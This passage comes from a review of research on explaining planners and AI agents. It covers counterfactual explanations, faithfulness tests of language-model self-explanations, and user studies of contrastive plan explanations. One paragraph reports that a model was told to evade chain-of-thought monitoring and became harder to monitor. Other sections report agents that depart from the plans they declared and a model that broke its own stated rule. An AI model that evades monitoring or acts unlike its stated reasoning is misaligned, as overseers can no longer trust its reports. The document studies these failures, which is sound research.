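| Llama 3.1 alone | 26% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 with the logic system | 68% | 87% |
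| GPT-4o alone | 42% | 40% |
| GPT with the logic system | 72% | 88% |

The logic system helps, but more than a quarter of its answers still failed the FactCC check. Neither score measures whether the answer gives the planner's actual reason.

The 26 question types and their logic must also be rewritten for each kind of problem. Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this work in *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search*. Their language model, Llama 3.3, identifies the type of question and the state, action or path it concerns. A rule-based check, which still involves a person, determines whether the saved tree contains enough evidence. If it doesn't, the planner runs more simulations from the relevant point. The language model then writes the answer from the tree's figures.

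They tested the system on 21 questions about an agent that crosses a slippery frozen lake without falling into holes. The language model identified the right type of question in 18 cases, the right state in 20 and the right action in 15. The evidence check was correct every time. According to the paper's table, 15 of the 21 answers passed every check for key information. (The text describing the table gives different figures for some of the individual checks.)

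These checks test whether an answer mentions the right things, not whether it is correct. The paper's sample answer explains why the agent moved left. It states that the agent rejected moving down because of a high risk of 34.1%, then lists the risk of moving down as 78.4%. Moving left has a risk of 58.4%, so moving down would have been safer if the 34.1% figure were right. The answer also omits one of the four possible moves. A program could catch the wrong number by comparing every figure in the text with the saved tree.

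Errors can also occur before the simulation. *TalkToAgent* (2025) uses language models to turn what-if questions about a learned controller into simulated runs. Fixed functions handle questions about particular actions or general tendencies in behaviour, but when the user proposes a different policy, a language model has to write it as code. The model may write a policy that the user didn't ask for, and the results will then be for the wrong policy even if the simulation is accurate. The system includes a debugging component to catch such mistakes.

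### Searching further after the decision

Lu and colleagues run extra simulations to avoid explanations based on incomplete evidence, but the planner made its decision on that incomplete evidence. Suppose the robot's search tried the side corridor only once, met a simulated crowd and recorded a cost of 17. When the user asks why the robot didn't go that way, the program runs 200 more simulations, finds an average cost of about 9, and answers, "Because the side corridor costs 9 on average and the short corridor costs 8."

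Both figures are right, and the user has good reason to stay with the short corridor. But the planner rejected the side corridor after one unlucky simulation, not because its average cost was 9, and it might have rejected a better route in the same way. For example, if the side corridor had cost 5 without a crowd and 15 with one, its average would have been 7, but a single simulated trip with a crowd would still have made it look bad.

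Further search can even show that the planner was wrong. In the earlier example, the robot could look through a window for a cost of 1 and then choose between the short and long corridors. Suppose the search tried this a few times and completed each trip by choosing a corridor at random. Its estimate would be about

1 + (8 + 9) / 2 = 9.5,

which is worse than the short corridor's 8. More simulations would build up the tree beyond the window and find that the robot should use what it sees there. The estimate would then approach 7.6, and looking first would turn out to be the better plan.

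The program should therefore save the tree as it was when the planner decided, and keep later results separate. For the side corridor, the explanation could read: "The planner had simulated this route once and met a crowd. In later simulations, the route's average cost was 9, compared with 8 for the route the planner chose." The user then learns how the planner reached its decision and whether the decision was good.

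### When the language model makes the plan

Now suppose a language model controls the robot. Given a description of the building, it writes a plan to fetch the key, unlock the door and take the short corridor. When the user asks why, it writes that taking the long corridor would be less efficient. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that such an explanation is unlikely to come from real introspection, because the model produces it by the same process as its other text, without information about that process. Asking for an explanation can also change the model's decision.

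Someone who knows the building can still write a formal planning model and check the plan against it. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) does this with a model that the agent can't see. In one version of the test, the agent must give a complete plan or declare the goal impossible. In another, it acts step by step, and an impossible action ends the attempt. The study found little evidence that prompting methods or agent designs give language models planning competence. Validating a plan can't show why the language model chose it.

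To test the stated reason, someone can change it and run the agent again, as with a conventional planner. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) applies the same principle to learned policies, accepting a claim that a change would alter the agent's decision only after running the policy on the changed state. A language model may answer differently each time, so the test has to compare rates:

1. Turn the explanation into a prediction, such as "if the long corridor cost 5, the robot would take it".
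2. Run the agent many times on the original problem.
3. Change the cost and run it equally often, each time in a new conversation so that it can't see its earlier answer.
4. Make a change that shouldn't matter, such as rewording the description, to see how much the rate varies anyway.

Suppose the results are as follows:

| Description of the building | Runs by the long corridor |
|---|---|
| Original, with a cost of 9 | 3 of 30 |
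| Reworded, with a cost of 9 | 4 of 30 |
| Original, with a cost of 5 | 24 of 30 |

The rate rises from 10% to 80%, an increase of 70 percentage points (standard error about 9). Rewording hardly changes the rate, so the agent's choice does depend on the cost, which matches its explanation. If only 5 of the 30 runs had used the long corridor at a cost of 5, the explanation would have failed the test.

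Passing this test doesn't show that the agent has any special knowledge of itself. At a cost of 5, the long corridor is the best route, so anyone could predict that a competent agent would take it. An explanation is more informative if it predicts something an observer wouldn't expect from the problem alone. For example, the agent might say that it avoids the long corridor because the description calls it "the old corridor". If removing the word "old" changes its route, the user has learned something about the agent.

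### Tests on single answers

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated such tests for replies to ordinary prompts. Their program, CHIVE, finds an unexpected reply, has another language model propose causes, and tests each cause by editing the prompt and collecting new replies, usually 30. In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B read a script containing the function randomNum(max, min) and gave the wrong range for the function's results in 26 of 30 replies. When CHIVE renamed the two inputs *a* and *b*, the error occurred in 1 of 30, so the names had caused most of the errors. Karvonen and colleagues count a predicted change as real if the rate moves by at least 50 percentage points, and as absent if it moves by at most 15. By this standard, the robot's explanation is true.

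Models are less reliable when they have to name the change themselves. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) asked models to alter an input so that their answer would change, but their answer to the altered input often wasn't the one they had predicted. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) also measured whether the alterations were as small as possible. Seven models made yes-or-no predictions about income, house prices and heart disease using two to four facts. The researchers obtained a prediction for every combination of facts, so they knew the smallest change that would reverse each answer.

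When the researchers asked only for a change that would reverse the answer, the models usually found one, but it was far too large. To make a house worth over $1.5 million, the model o3 often chose the largest house allowed, with every feature at its maximum. When the researchers asked for the smallest change, the models usually changed too little. For the income task, the share of changes that reversed the answer fell from 97% to 36% on average. If the delivery robot would switch to the long corridor only at a cost below 6, the equivalent explanations would be "I would take the long corridor if it cost nothing", which is true but gives the user little information, and "I would take it if it cost 8", which is false.

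Larger models may be better at finding edits that change their own answers. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on film reviews and on whether one sentence follows from another. With each doubling in model size, the share of edits that changed the model's answer rose by 12 percentage points. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues found no clear link between success and general ability, but they required the smallest possible change and tested no very small models. Kalyvas and colleagues also found that asking a model to identify its reasons first made its edits look more like human reasoning but less likely to change its answer, so an explanation can become more convincing even as it becomes less accurate.

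Another way to test an explanation is to see whether it helps an observer predict the model's answers to related questions, which researchers call *counterfactual simulatability*. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had five language models predict the answers of 18 others, with and without their explanations. The test used 7,000 pairs of similar cases, mostly about health, business and ethics. They measured the share of the possible improvement that the explanations achieved:

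gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30 = 30%. The observed gains ranged from 11% to 37%, so the explanations contained useful information. However, between 5% and 15% of them led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it swerved, contrary to that principle.

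Some of these failures may reflect random variation, because each model answered each question only once. Repeated runs would distinguish unstable answers from false explanations. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, also found that explanations helped both people and language models predict yes-or-no answers. The average gain was about 31 percentage points for a weaker observer model and 15 for a stronger one, which needed less help.

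The evidence is mixed on whether models have private knowledge of their own behaviour. Mayne, Kang and colleagues found that a model's own explanations helped observers more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, which they take as a sign of self-knowledge. Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models on the results of prompt edits, and each model predicted the other's behaviour just as well as its own. The experiments differ too much to settle the question, since one compared explanations and the other compared predictions after training. Users still have to test a model's explanations whether or not it has such knowledge.

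### Whether agents follow their stated plans

A comparison between two plans also assumes that the agent will carry out the one it proposes. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, had three language models write plans for website tasks, software repairs and household tasks in a simulator. The models then acted step by step with the plan in view. A program checked whether they carried out the planned steps in order, allowing extra actions in between. They did so in 12% to 68% of runs, depending on the model and the tasks.

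Agents were less likely to keep to longer plans. On one set of website tasks, the model DeepSeek-V4 kept to 39% of plans with four or five steps but only 6% of those with more than ten. Departing from a plan can be sensible, for instance when a corridor turns out to be closed, and the checking program may have missed some steps. But the departures weren't generally improvements, since forcing agents to follow the structure of their plans raised success from 48% to 92% on the household tasks and from 36% to 44% on the software repairs.

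Agents are much more consistent over a single step. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, studied language models playing poker. When the models stated their decision on a separate line before acting, their action differed from it in fewer than 2% of cases. When a program inferred the decision from their free-form reasoning, the apparent rate was 22% to 26%, mostly because the program mistook moves the models had only considered for their decisions. Anyone comparing an agent's words with its actions should therefore ask for the decision in a form that a program can read reliably.

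The models' decisions followed less reliably from their reasons. In one hand, Claude Haiku 4.5 estimated its chance of winning at 42% and stated a rule to raise the bet if that chance was above about 22%, but then decided only to match the current bet. A user who trusted the rule might conclude that the model would have raised if its chances had been better, although 42% was already above the rule's threshold. Haiku broke its stated rule in this way in 13.9% of decisions, and telling it to apply the rule mechanically reduced the figure to 6.8%.

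A more direct test is to change the agent's stated reasoning. *Project Ariadne* (2026) replaces one step in the reasoning with a contradictory one and runs the agent again from that point. If the robot's agent writes "the long corridor costs 9", the tester could change this to "the long corridor costs 5" and see whether the route changes. *Plans Fade Fast* (2026) replays the same series of actions with and without the written plan and compares the model's internal activity. Removing the plan also shortens the text, so according to the paper, testers should also compare the results with those for unrelated text of the same length and for the plan with its steps shuffled. Such tests can show whether the written plan affects the agent's behavior, but not whether the plan mentions everything that affects it.

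According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's *Safety overview: GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) reported that people could monitor the model through its stated reasoning substantially less well than they could GPT-5.6. OpenAI noted that the findings came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring. In November, Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, concluded from two indirect measures that models will become harder to monitor in this way as they become more capable. A language model's written reasoning is therefore weaker evidence than a saved search tree, which contains the figures the planner actually used.

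### From single answers to plans

The method of rerunning can be applied to plans more easily than the percentages can. Most of the experiments on self-explanations used questions with two possible answers, and none tested an agent's account of what would have changed its whole plan by running the task again. A gain of 11% to 37% in predicting yes-or-no answers is therefore weak evidence of how well an explanation predicts a ten-step plan.

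One difficulty is deciding what the explanation should predict. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) points out that an explanation of a news summary may tell a reader which event a new summary will include, but not its exact wording. Likewise, an explanation of the robot's plan may predict whether the robot fetches the key, but not every turn it takes. Testers should choose which feature the explanation should predict before the runs begin, because they can always find some difference between two long plans afterward and count it as a success.

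Testers also have to decide when to make the change. They test replanning if they tell the agent at the start that the key is missing, and continuation if they remove the key after the agent has written its plan. An agent may do well at one and badly at the other. In a simulator, testers can also use the same crowds in both sets of runs, so that differences in luck don't hide the effect of the change.

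Smaller effects take more runs to detect. Five runs of each version will often reveal a rise from 10% to 80% in the use of the long corridor. Reliably detecting a rise from 10% to 20% takes about 200 runs of each. That many runs may be practical for short answers or in a fast simulator, but seldom for a robot that has to walk down the corridor every time.

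## Do comparisons help people judge and improve a plan?

Comparisons helped people perform better in several tests where they had to improve or judge a plan, although some of the benefit may come from seeing more options. Other researchers asked people how satisfied they were, how much they trusted the system or which explanation they preferred. The findings on trust and preference are mixed.

### Improving a plan step by step

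In the largest study, Eifler and colleagues tested the answers that tell users what they would have to give up. They recruited crowd workers through Prolific, a website for paid research studies, and gave them three problems: a parent's afternoon of errands and lifts, deliveries by two trucks with limited fuel, and data collection by a Mars rover. For each problem, they gathered results from 50 people who could ask questions about the plan and 50 who couldn't. They assigned people to these groups at random and kept them in the same group when inviting them back for later problems.

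Each problem had 13 to 15 optional properties, such as delivering a certain package, each worth a fixed number of points. Participants chose which properties the planner had to satisfy, looked at the resulting plan and chose again, for up to 30 minutes. They received £5 and could earn up to £2.50 more, depending on the points for their best plan. People in the question group could also ask why a plan lacked a property or why no plan existed.

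The question group had the higher average score on all three problems. The table gives the p-value for the difference in averages, which is the probability of a difference at least that large if the questions had no effect.

| Problem | After 9 minutes | After 18 minutes | After 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent's afternoon | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Truck deliveries | 0.46 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Mars rover | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.88 |

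The evidence for a benefit is good in two problems and absent in the third. Eifler and colleagues plot the scores over time but don't give a number for the size of the gain. In the truck problem, both groups did equally well at first, and then the control group's progress slowed. In the rover problem, the question group made faster progress early on, but the control group caught up. The rover problem had 102 sets of conflicting properties, compared with 25 and 37 in the other two, and people who had used the tool before did better at it than newcomers. Among these returning users, the advantage of asking questions looked larger but was not statistically significant.

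The way the researchers selected participants favours the question group. They removed anyone in that group who never asked a question, which was about a quarter of those using the tool for the first time. They could not apply this test to the control group. Suppose that the questions have no effect, that a quarter of all people make little effort and reach 50% of the possible points, and that the rest reach 70%. The control group then averages

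0.75 × 70 + 0.25 × 50 = 65%.

If the people who make little effort also ask no questions, removing them leaves the question group with an average of 70%, and the questions appear to add five points.

Eifler, Brandao and colleagues describe an earlier version of the study, with 20 people per group, in *Plan-Property Dependencies are Useful*. In the truck problem, they removed 9 of 29 people from the question group but 2 of 22 from the control group. They removed nobody in the parent's problem, but 14 of the 20 people in that question group had already passed the selection in the truck problem. The removals may therefore have contributed even to the clearest result. Comparing everyone originally assigned to each group would avoid this bias.

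In the smaller study, people who asked more questions tended to score higher, with a correlation of about 0.3 on each of the three problems. None of the correlations was statistically significant, and keen participants may have both asked more questions and worked harder.

People were poor judges of whether the questions had helped them. In the larger study, they rated the questions' helpfulness 6 out of 7 on average in all three problems, including the rover problem, where their final plans were not measurably better than the control group's. In the smaller study, the question group was only slightly more confident that they knew which properties could go together.

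The fixed points made it possible to score the plans, but they limit what the study can show. A program given the points could have computed the best plan by itself. Real users often start with unsettled priorities and revise them as they learn what is possible. The study tested whether people could find a good compromise between given priorities, not whether the answers helped them decide what they wanted.

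### Satisfaction with a comparison

Krarup and colleagues also let people explore alternatives, in a study with 20 volunteers, most of them students, engineers, software developers or academics. The volunteers imagined working in the warehouse and questioned Tom and Jerry's plan until they felt they understood it or no longer found the tool useful. All 20, including the control group, could ask questions and see the resulting plan next to the original. For ten of them, chosen at random, the tool also showed the differences in colour and highlighted the costs.

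The group with highlighting gave the explanations a median satisfaction rating of 4 out of 5, compared with 3 in the control group. It also asked more questions on average (5.1 versus 3.7) and spent slightly longer with the tool (24.2 minutes versus 21.1).

Krarup and colleagues report a t-value of 5.57 for the difference in satisfaction and a p-value of about 0.0000001. With ten people in each group, that t-value would give a p-value of about 0.00003. The reported p-value is consistent with about 160 ratings, or eight per person, so the researchers seem to have treated each rating as if it came from a different person. Because one person's ratings tend to be similar, this makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

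Even if the difference is real, it shows only that people liked the highlighting. The researchers also write that users quickly arrived at the plans they wanted. But the study didn't track why people stopped asking questions, so some may have been bored or given up. The written comments suggest that highlighting was not enough for everyone. One participant wanted an argument for using one thing over another, and a second wanted the explanation as a sentence.

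*Towards providing explanations for robot motion planning* (Brandão, Canal and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 29 roboticists with a median of four years' experience in motion planning, which works out how a robot's body and joints should move through space. Each participant rated four explanations from 1 (very dissatisfied) to 7 (very satisfied).

Only two of the four explanations compared the planner's movement with one the user expected. In one case, the user's movement would have caused a collision, so the program found the closest movement that was possible and reported that the planner's movement had a lower cost. In the other, the program reported that the planner would have found a movement like the user's if it had searched for 30 seconds instead of 10. The remaining two explained why the planner had found no movement at all.

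The median rating was 6 for every explanation. The roboticists gave a median of 4 when asked whether their current planners provide satisfactory reasons for failure, but this is not a proper control. That question concerned only failures, and they answered it from their memories of various tools, whereas they rated the explanations from prepared examples. They also did not have to use the explanations to make a decision. Their comments are more useful than the scores. Three wanted to know why the search for the other movement took longer, such as whether it led through a narrow passage. One thought the comparison of costs might be obvious to experts and would suit lay users better.

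### Judging whether a plan is the best one

Each participant in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* received a set of prices, such as $1 per second of travel time, with further prices for collisions and for intruding on people in the building. They then saw three plans for a robot's delivery, one at a time, judged whether each was the best available at those prices, and rated their confidence from 0 to 4. Half of the plans in the study were the best, and the other half came from a planner with different priorities.

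Sukkerd and colleagues recruited 106 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, another site for paid online tasks, and excluded seven who gave invalid answers. The 49 people in the control group saw the robot's route on a map, with its expected travel time, collisions and intrusiveness. The other 50 also saw one to three alternative routes, each with an explanation of what the robot would gain and lose by taking it.

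The explanations multiplied the odds of a correct judgement by about 3.8, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 7. The researchers' statistical model implies the following success rates for a typical participant and question:

| Robot's plan | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| The best at the given prices | 68% | 89% |
| Not the best | 44% | 75% |

When the robot's plan was wrong for them, people without explanations did slightly worse than the 50% expected from guessing. Users most need help in this case, because an agent with the wrong priorities will keep proposing unsuitable plans until somebody notices.

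The explanations also raised people's confidence by 0.42 points. But people were about as confident when the robot's plan was wrong for them as when it was right, so they could not have used their confidence to spot a bad plan.

The alternative routes probably helped because participants who saw them could calculate each one's cost at the given prices and compare it with the cost of the robot's plan. The control group could also calculate the cost of the robot's plan, but they had to guess from the map whether a cheaper route existed.

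The alternatives shown can prove that a plan is not the best, but they can't prove that it is, because each improves on one objective and the user's preferred route may be a compromise that the program doesn't show. The researchers also set the prices, just as Eifler and colleagues set the points in their study, but people judging a plan by their own priorities may not be able to put a price on a collision.

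### Trust and preference

Most of the evidence on trust comes from Winikoff, whose explanations list an agent's reasons for an action. Participants read three scenes about a pancake-making robot and three about a search-and-rescue drone. One group saw the full list of reasons, a second saw a contrastive explanation, which gave only the reasons for choosing the action over a particular alternative, and a third saw no explanation. Winikoff removed people who failed attention checks or gave inconsistent answers about trust, which left 104 of the 161 responses, or about 35 people per group.

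The table gives the median trust in each system on a scale from 1 to 5.

| System | Contrastive explanation | Full explanation | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancake robot | 3.5 | 3.0 | 3.33 |
| Rescue drone | 3.67 | 3.17 | 3.5 |

(In one passage, the paper gives the two figures for full explanations the other way round, but the order of the three groups is the same either way.)

People trusted both systems more after contrastive explanations than after full ones (p = 0.009 and p = 0.042). But neither kind of explanation changed trust significantly compared with no explanation.

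Winikoff also states in the discussion that full explanations reduced trust compared with none, but that difference was not significant either. The significant result was on a separate question, whether the system had done what it should. In two of the six scenes, people were less likely to think so after a full explanation than after none.

The evidence on understanding is weaker still. People with contrastive explanations reported a better understanding than those with full ones in only one scene, with a p-value of 0.041. If the type of explanation made no difference and the six tests were independent, the chance of at least one such result would be

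1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 26%.

The contrastive explanations were also shorter, so the difference in trust may be due to their length rather than the contrast. Winikoff suspects that long or complicated explanations reduce trust. Researchers could test this by comparing contrastive explanations with equally short lists of reasons that have no foil.

More trust is also not always better. The systems in these scenes behaved sensibly, so trusting them was appropriate. The study can't show whether people would have become more suspicious of a bad decision, which would matter more to someone supervising the robot. The study by Sukkerd and colleagues is more informative on this point because half of its plans were wrong for the user.

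Winikoff also asked all participants which explanation they preferred for each scene. They preferred the contrastive one in two scenes and the full one in two others, and had no significant preference in the last two. The RADAR-X experiment described earlier also found no general preference for comparisons with a particular plan. However, it recorded only what students wanted to know and did not test whether the answer would have helped them choose.

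*From Facts to Foils* (Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang, 2025) compared counterfactual explanations with causal ones, which give the reasons for what happened, but for automation rules in homes and offices rather than for plans. Seventeen people, recruited through personal contacts, saw six scenes in which a device did something unexpected. For each scene, they ranked the causal explanation, the counterfactual explanation and no explanation. In one scene, the brightness of a room was at 70%. The causal explanation was that only one person was in the room, and the counterfactual one was that the brightness would be at 100% if a device were connected to the projector.

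Participants had no clear favourite between the causal and counterfactual explanations. They ranked the causal one first slightly more often, but they also ranked it last more often. Having no explanation was generally the least popular choice. On a five-point scale, people rated the language of the causal explanations much higher (4.24 compared with 2.94) and the content of the counterfactual ones slightly higher (3.65 compared with 3.53). The difference in content is two points in total across all 17 people, so it could easily be due to chance. Trapp and colleagues report no statistical tests.

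The paper concludes that causal explanations suit people under time pressure, and counterfactual ones suit people who want to change the situation. Both conclusions are plausible, but the evidence for them is thin. People favoured causal explanations most in the first two scenes, so they may have needed time to get used to the counterfactual wording. The paper's account of which explanations people could act on is also confusing. It says the second scene offered a useful suggestion, but the explanation there was that the door would be open if it were not before 8:30 a.m. It says nobody could change anything in the fifth scene, but the explanation there involved opening a door and a window. The paper may have mixed up the two scenes.

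### Performance, speed and opinion

The strongest results are for performance: people found better plans in two of Eifler and colleagues' problems and made more accurate judgements in Sukkerd and colleagues' study. People's opinions of explanations don't reliably match their performance. In the rover problem, people rated the explanations as very helpful but did not measurably improve. Winikoff's participants sometimes preferred full explanations, even though people trusted the systems less after reading them. Studies that measure only satisfaction, such as those by Krarup and Brandão, therefore can't show that comparisons lead to better decisions.

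Little is known about speed, because none of these studies measured how long people took to reach a correct decision. The scores over time provide indirect evidence for the parent's afternoon, where the question group was ahead from the start and so reached a given average score sooner. In Krarup and colleagues' study, people with highlighted comparisons spent longer with the tool, but they could continue as long as they liked, so the extra time may reflect interest rather than difficulty. *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations* (2020) set out to measure how long people looked at an explanation. That time alone would not show how quickly they reached a correct decision, since an explanation that takes a minute to read may save ten minutes of trying out other plans.

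### More options or a better explanation?

In Sukkerd and colleagues' study, participants who received explanations saw routes that the control group did not. The figures for those routes may have been all they needed. The robot's closing statement that the gain was not worth the loss did not help participants apply their own prices. A plain list of routes might have worked just as well.

Krarup and colleagues avoided this problem by showing alternative plans to both groups, but they measured only satisfaction. Eifler and colleagues partly avoided it by letting people in both groups request as many plans as they had time for. However, the answers still gave the group that could ask questions extra information about its options. For example, someone who learned that the planner could add a property had found a better plan without searching for it.

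A trial with the delivery robot could separate the two effects. Participants would play the building manager and decide whether to lend out the key, given a limit on the extra cost they would accept. The researchers would assign them at random to three groups:

| Group | Information about the robot's routes |
|---|---|
| Plan only | The proposed plan costs 6. |
| Plan and options | The proposed plan costs 6. The long corridor costs 9 and the stairs cost 12. |
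| Plan, options and explanation | The same figures, with the statement that the best route without the key is the long corridor, which costs 3 more because the short corridor is behind a locked door. |

The difference between the first two groups would measure the benefit of seeing more options, and the difference between the last two would measure what the explanation adds. The second group should also read text about the routes that doesn't compare them, so that it has as much to read as the group that gets the explanation. Lending the key should be the right decision in half the cases, because otherwise people could do well by always giving the same answer.

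Even if the explanation makes no difference to this decision, it might help with the next one. The researchers could test this by then asking a question that the list of costs doesn't answer, such as what the trip would cost without the key if someone left the door open. People who know that the key is only needed to open the door can work out that the short corridor would then cost 3, while those who have seen only the list of costs would have to guess.

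Such a trial would need more people than most of these studies had, because the explanation may improve decisions less than the options do. If 75% of people decide correctly with the options alone and 85% with both the options and the explanation, the trial would need about 250 independent answers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

To test the effect of showing a single alternative plan, Eifler and colleagues' experiment would need a different third group. When someone in that group asked why the plan lacked a property, the program would show one plan that had it, without mentioning any conflict. People might wrongly conclude that everything missing from that plan was impossible, as with the unposted letter in the earlier example. If they still found plans as good as the question group's, one alternative would be enough, and the program wouldn't have to compute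 every conflict in advance.

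## Do comparisons help people understand and correct an agent?

Unlike a plan, a learned policy has no list of steps to read, so people have to infer from examples how the agent will behave in situations they haven't seen. After a failure, they may also want to find the decision that caused it and work out what the agent should have done instead. Comparisons have helped people recognise an agent's aims and find out why it failed, but they showed no benefit in an experiment that asked people to correct an agent's decisions.

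### Learning from ten crashes

Gajcin and Dusparic ran that experiment in 2024 to test ACTER, their program that searches for a changed series of actions that would have avoided a failure. They recruited 60 people from English-speaking countries through Prolific and split them into two groups. Everyone saw ten crashes in simulated highway driving, each with an explanation from ACTER. One group's explanations gave the earlier action to change and a better alternative, and the researchers left the alternative out of the other group's explanations.

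Participants then saw new crashes without explanations. For each one, they had to identify the action to change and say how to prevent the crash. The researchers asked ten questions but dropped one because of an error in its pictures.

| | Had seen the action and the alternative | Had seen only the action |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the action to change | 42.59% | 42.22% |
| Prevented the crash | 17.03% | 18.5% |

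These percentages are consistent with two groups of 30 people, with 270 answers per group. The group that had seen alternatives would then have identified the right action 115 times, compared with 114 for the other group, and prevented 46 crashes, compared with 50. If every answer is treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the effect on preventing crashes runs from a loss of about 8 percentage points to a gain of 5. The true interval is wider, because one person's answers tend to be similar. The result is evidence against a large benefit but doesn't rule out a small one.

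The design isolates the value of the alternative action, since both groups learned when the agent should have acted differently. It can't show whether either explanation is better than none, because everyone received one. People who had only watched the ten crashes might have found the right action in 25% of the new ones, which would mean both explanations helped, or in 42%, which would mean neither did. ACTER considered the last five actions before each crash, so someone guessing among those five would be right 20% of the time. Participants did better than that, but may have relied on their own driving experience.

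The test also measured only what people could apply to new crashes. Someone investigating a particular crash could read the alternative in ACTER's explanation of that crash. The experiment provides no evidence against that use.

### Confidence without accuracy

After the test, participants rated the explanations from 1 to 5, and the group that had seen alternatives gave higher ratings on every measure. Gajcin and Dusparic found significant differences in the ratings of how detailed (p = 0.0085), useful (0.0348) and actionable (0.0465) the explanations were. That group also reported more confidence that they understood the agent (0.0342). The differences in satisfaction (0.0502), reliability (0.0747), trustworthiness (0.1115) and completeness (0.2478) were not significant.

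This evidence is weaker than it looks. The researchers used one-tailed tests, which look for a difference only in the expected direction. Two-tailed tests would roughly double the p-values, leaving only the rating for detail below 0.05. That rating is poor evidence of an explanation's value, because adding an alternative necessarily adds detail.

These people were more confident but no better at preventing crashes. Gajcin and Dusparic call this worrying, since people may rely on an agent without understanding it. They relate it to 2023 experiments by Celar and Byrne, in which counterfactual explanations gave people false confidence when predicting the decisions of programs trained on labelled examples.

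However, the ACTER study measured only general confidence, at the end, so it can't show whether people felt sure of their wrong answers. Sukkerd and colleagues avoided this problem by asking after every judgement. The group without alternatives may also have been underconfident. False confidence is therefore a plausible risk of these explanations, but this experiment doesn't establish it.

### Altered situations instead of altered actions

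Most studies of learned agents test explanations that describe an *altered state*, a situation in which the agent would have acted differently, like the false door reading given to the delivery robot. Their results therefore don't show whether people benefit from comparing sequences of actions.

In an early study, *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021), people without expertise in machine learning had to work out which of two agents playing the video game Space Invaders was flawed. The flawed agent couldn't see the laser cannon at the bottom of the screen. *GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) reports that the explanations, which were altered pictures of the game, helped people tell the two agents apart, but that the task was fairly simple. If the altered pictures often change other objects and never the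 cannon, the agent probably ignores the cannon.

Huber and colleagues set harder tasks with three agents that played Pacman. One agent valued eating blue ghosts most, one valued only power pills, and one tried to stay alive. Participants saw five typical situations for each agent and chose the objects that mattered most to its strategy. One group also saw altered states from the researchers' new method, a second saw those from the 2021 method, and a third saw no explanations. Each participant could score up to three points, one per agent.

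The average score was 1.65 with the new method, 1.18 with the older one and 0.8 without explanations. The researchers had removed 7 of the 30 people in the first group and nobody in the last, partly because they could check only in the groups with explanations whether people had looked at them. This can't account for the whole gain. If all seven had scored nothing, the group's average would still have been

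23 × 1.65 / 30 ≈ 1.27.

It is less clear whether people learned from the counterfactual claims themselves. In computational tests with these agents, the new method's altered states led to the intended action in 46% to 59% of cases, compared with 20% to 28% for the older method. People may have learned mainly from seeing which objects changed, and the test asked them to name important objects.

The better understanding did not help participants choose an agent. When they had to decide which of two agents would score more points or survive longer, the three groups did equally well within the margin of error. Huber and colleagues suggest that this choice also requires knowledge of the game. People often assume that the agent that survives longer will score more, but an aggressive agent can score more by eating blue ghosts.

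Participants weren't satisfied with the altered states either. In the first task, satisfaction with the older method averaged 3.20 out of 5, compared with 3.77 without explanations. Huber and colleagues report that the new method didn't raise satisfaction compared with no explanation (one-tailed p = 0.996). A p-value so close to 1 means that satisfaction was much lower with the new method relative to the variation in ratings, so the method probably lowered satisfaction too. Some participants complained about visual errors in the pictures. Participants' low ratings and better scores are the reverse of the ACTER result, where ratings rose but scores didn't.

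*RACCER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2023) uses altered states that the agent can easily reach, as in the bicycle-hire simulation, and compares them with those from Huber and colleagues' method. The agents moved around a grid, past trees and walls, to shoot a dragon. For each of two agents, participants saw ten situations, each with two altered states, and then predicted the agent's action in ten new situations without explanations.

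The 63 people who saw reachable states predicted 76.19% of the actions correctly, compared with 70.94% for the 58 people in the other group (p = 0.0185). This study also had no group without explanations. The rival method was at a disadvantage too, because its designers had developed it for pictures. In this grid world, its altered states led to the intended action only 58% of the time, while RACCER's always did. So the five-point difference may have arisen more because false examples misled people than because reachable ones helped them.

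Participants again found it difficult to choose between the agents. One agent preferred cheap routes and the other preferred fast ones, and participants had to say which suited a given priority. They were right 53.17% of the time with RACCER and 58.62% with the other method, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

### Seeing what the agent expected

In a more recent experiment, people had to find out why an agent had failed. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) used an agent with a *world model*, a neural network that predicts how actions change the agent's surroundings. They trained a second network that takes an action and its result and generates a picture of the situation that would have come before. If the user thinks the agent should have done something else, this picture shows what the agent would have needed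 to see to do that.

The agents had to make coffee in a simple game world with odd recipes, some of which called for lava. The researchers then changed the surroundings so that the agents failed. All 70 participants watched videos of the failures and saw four snapshots from each. A randomly chosen group of 37 also saw the generated picture next to each snapshot. Participants named the cause by picking one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right.

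| Change to the surroundings | Correct with generated pictures | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
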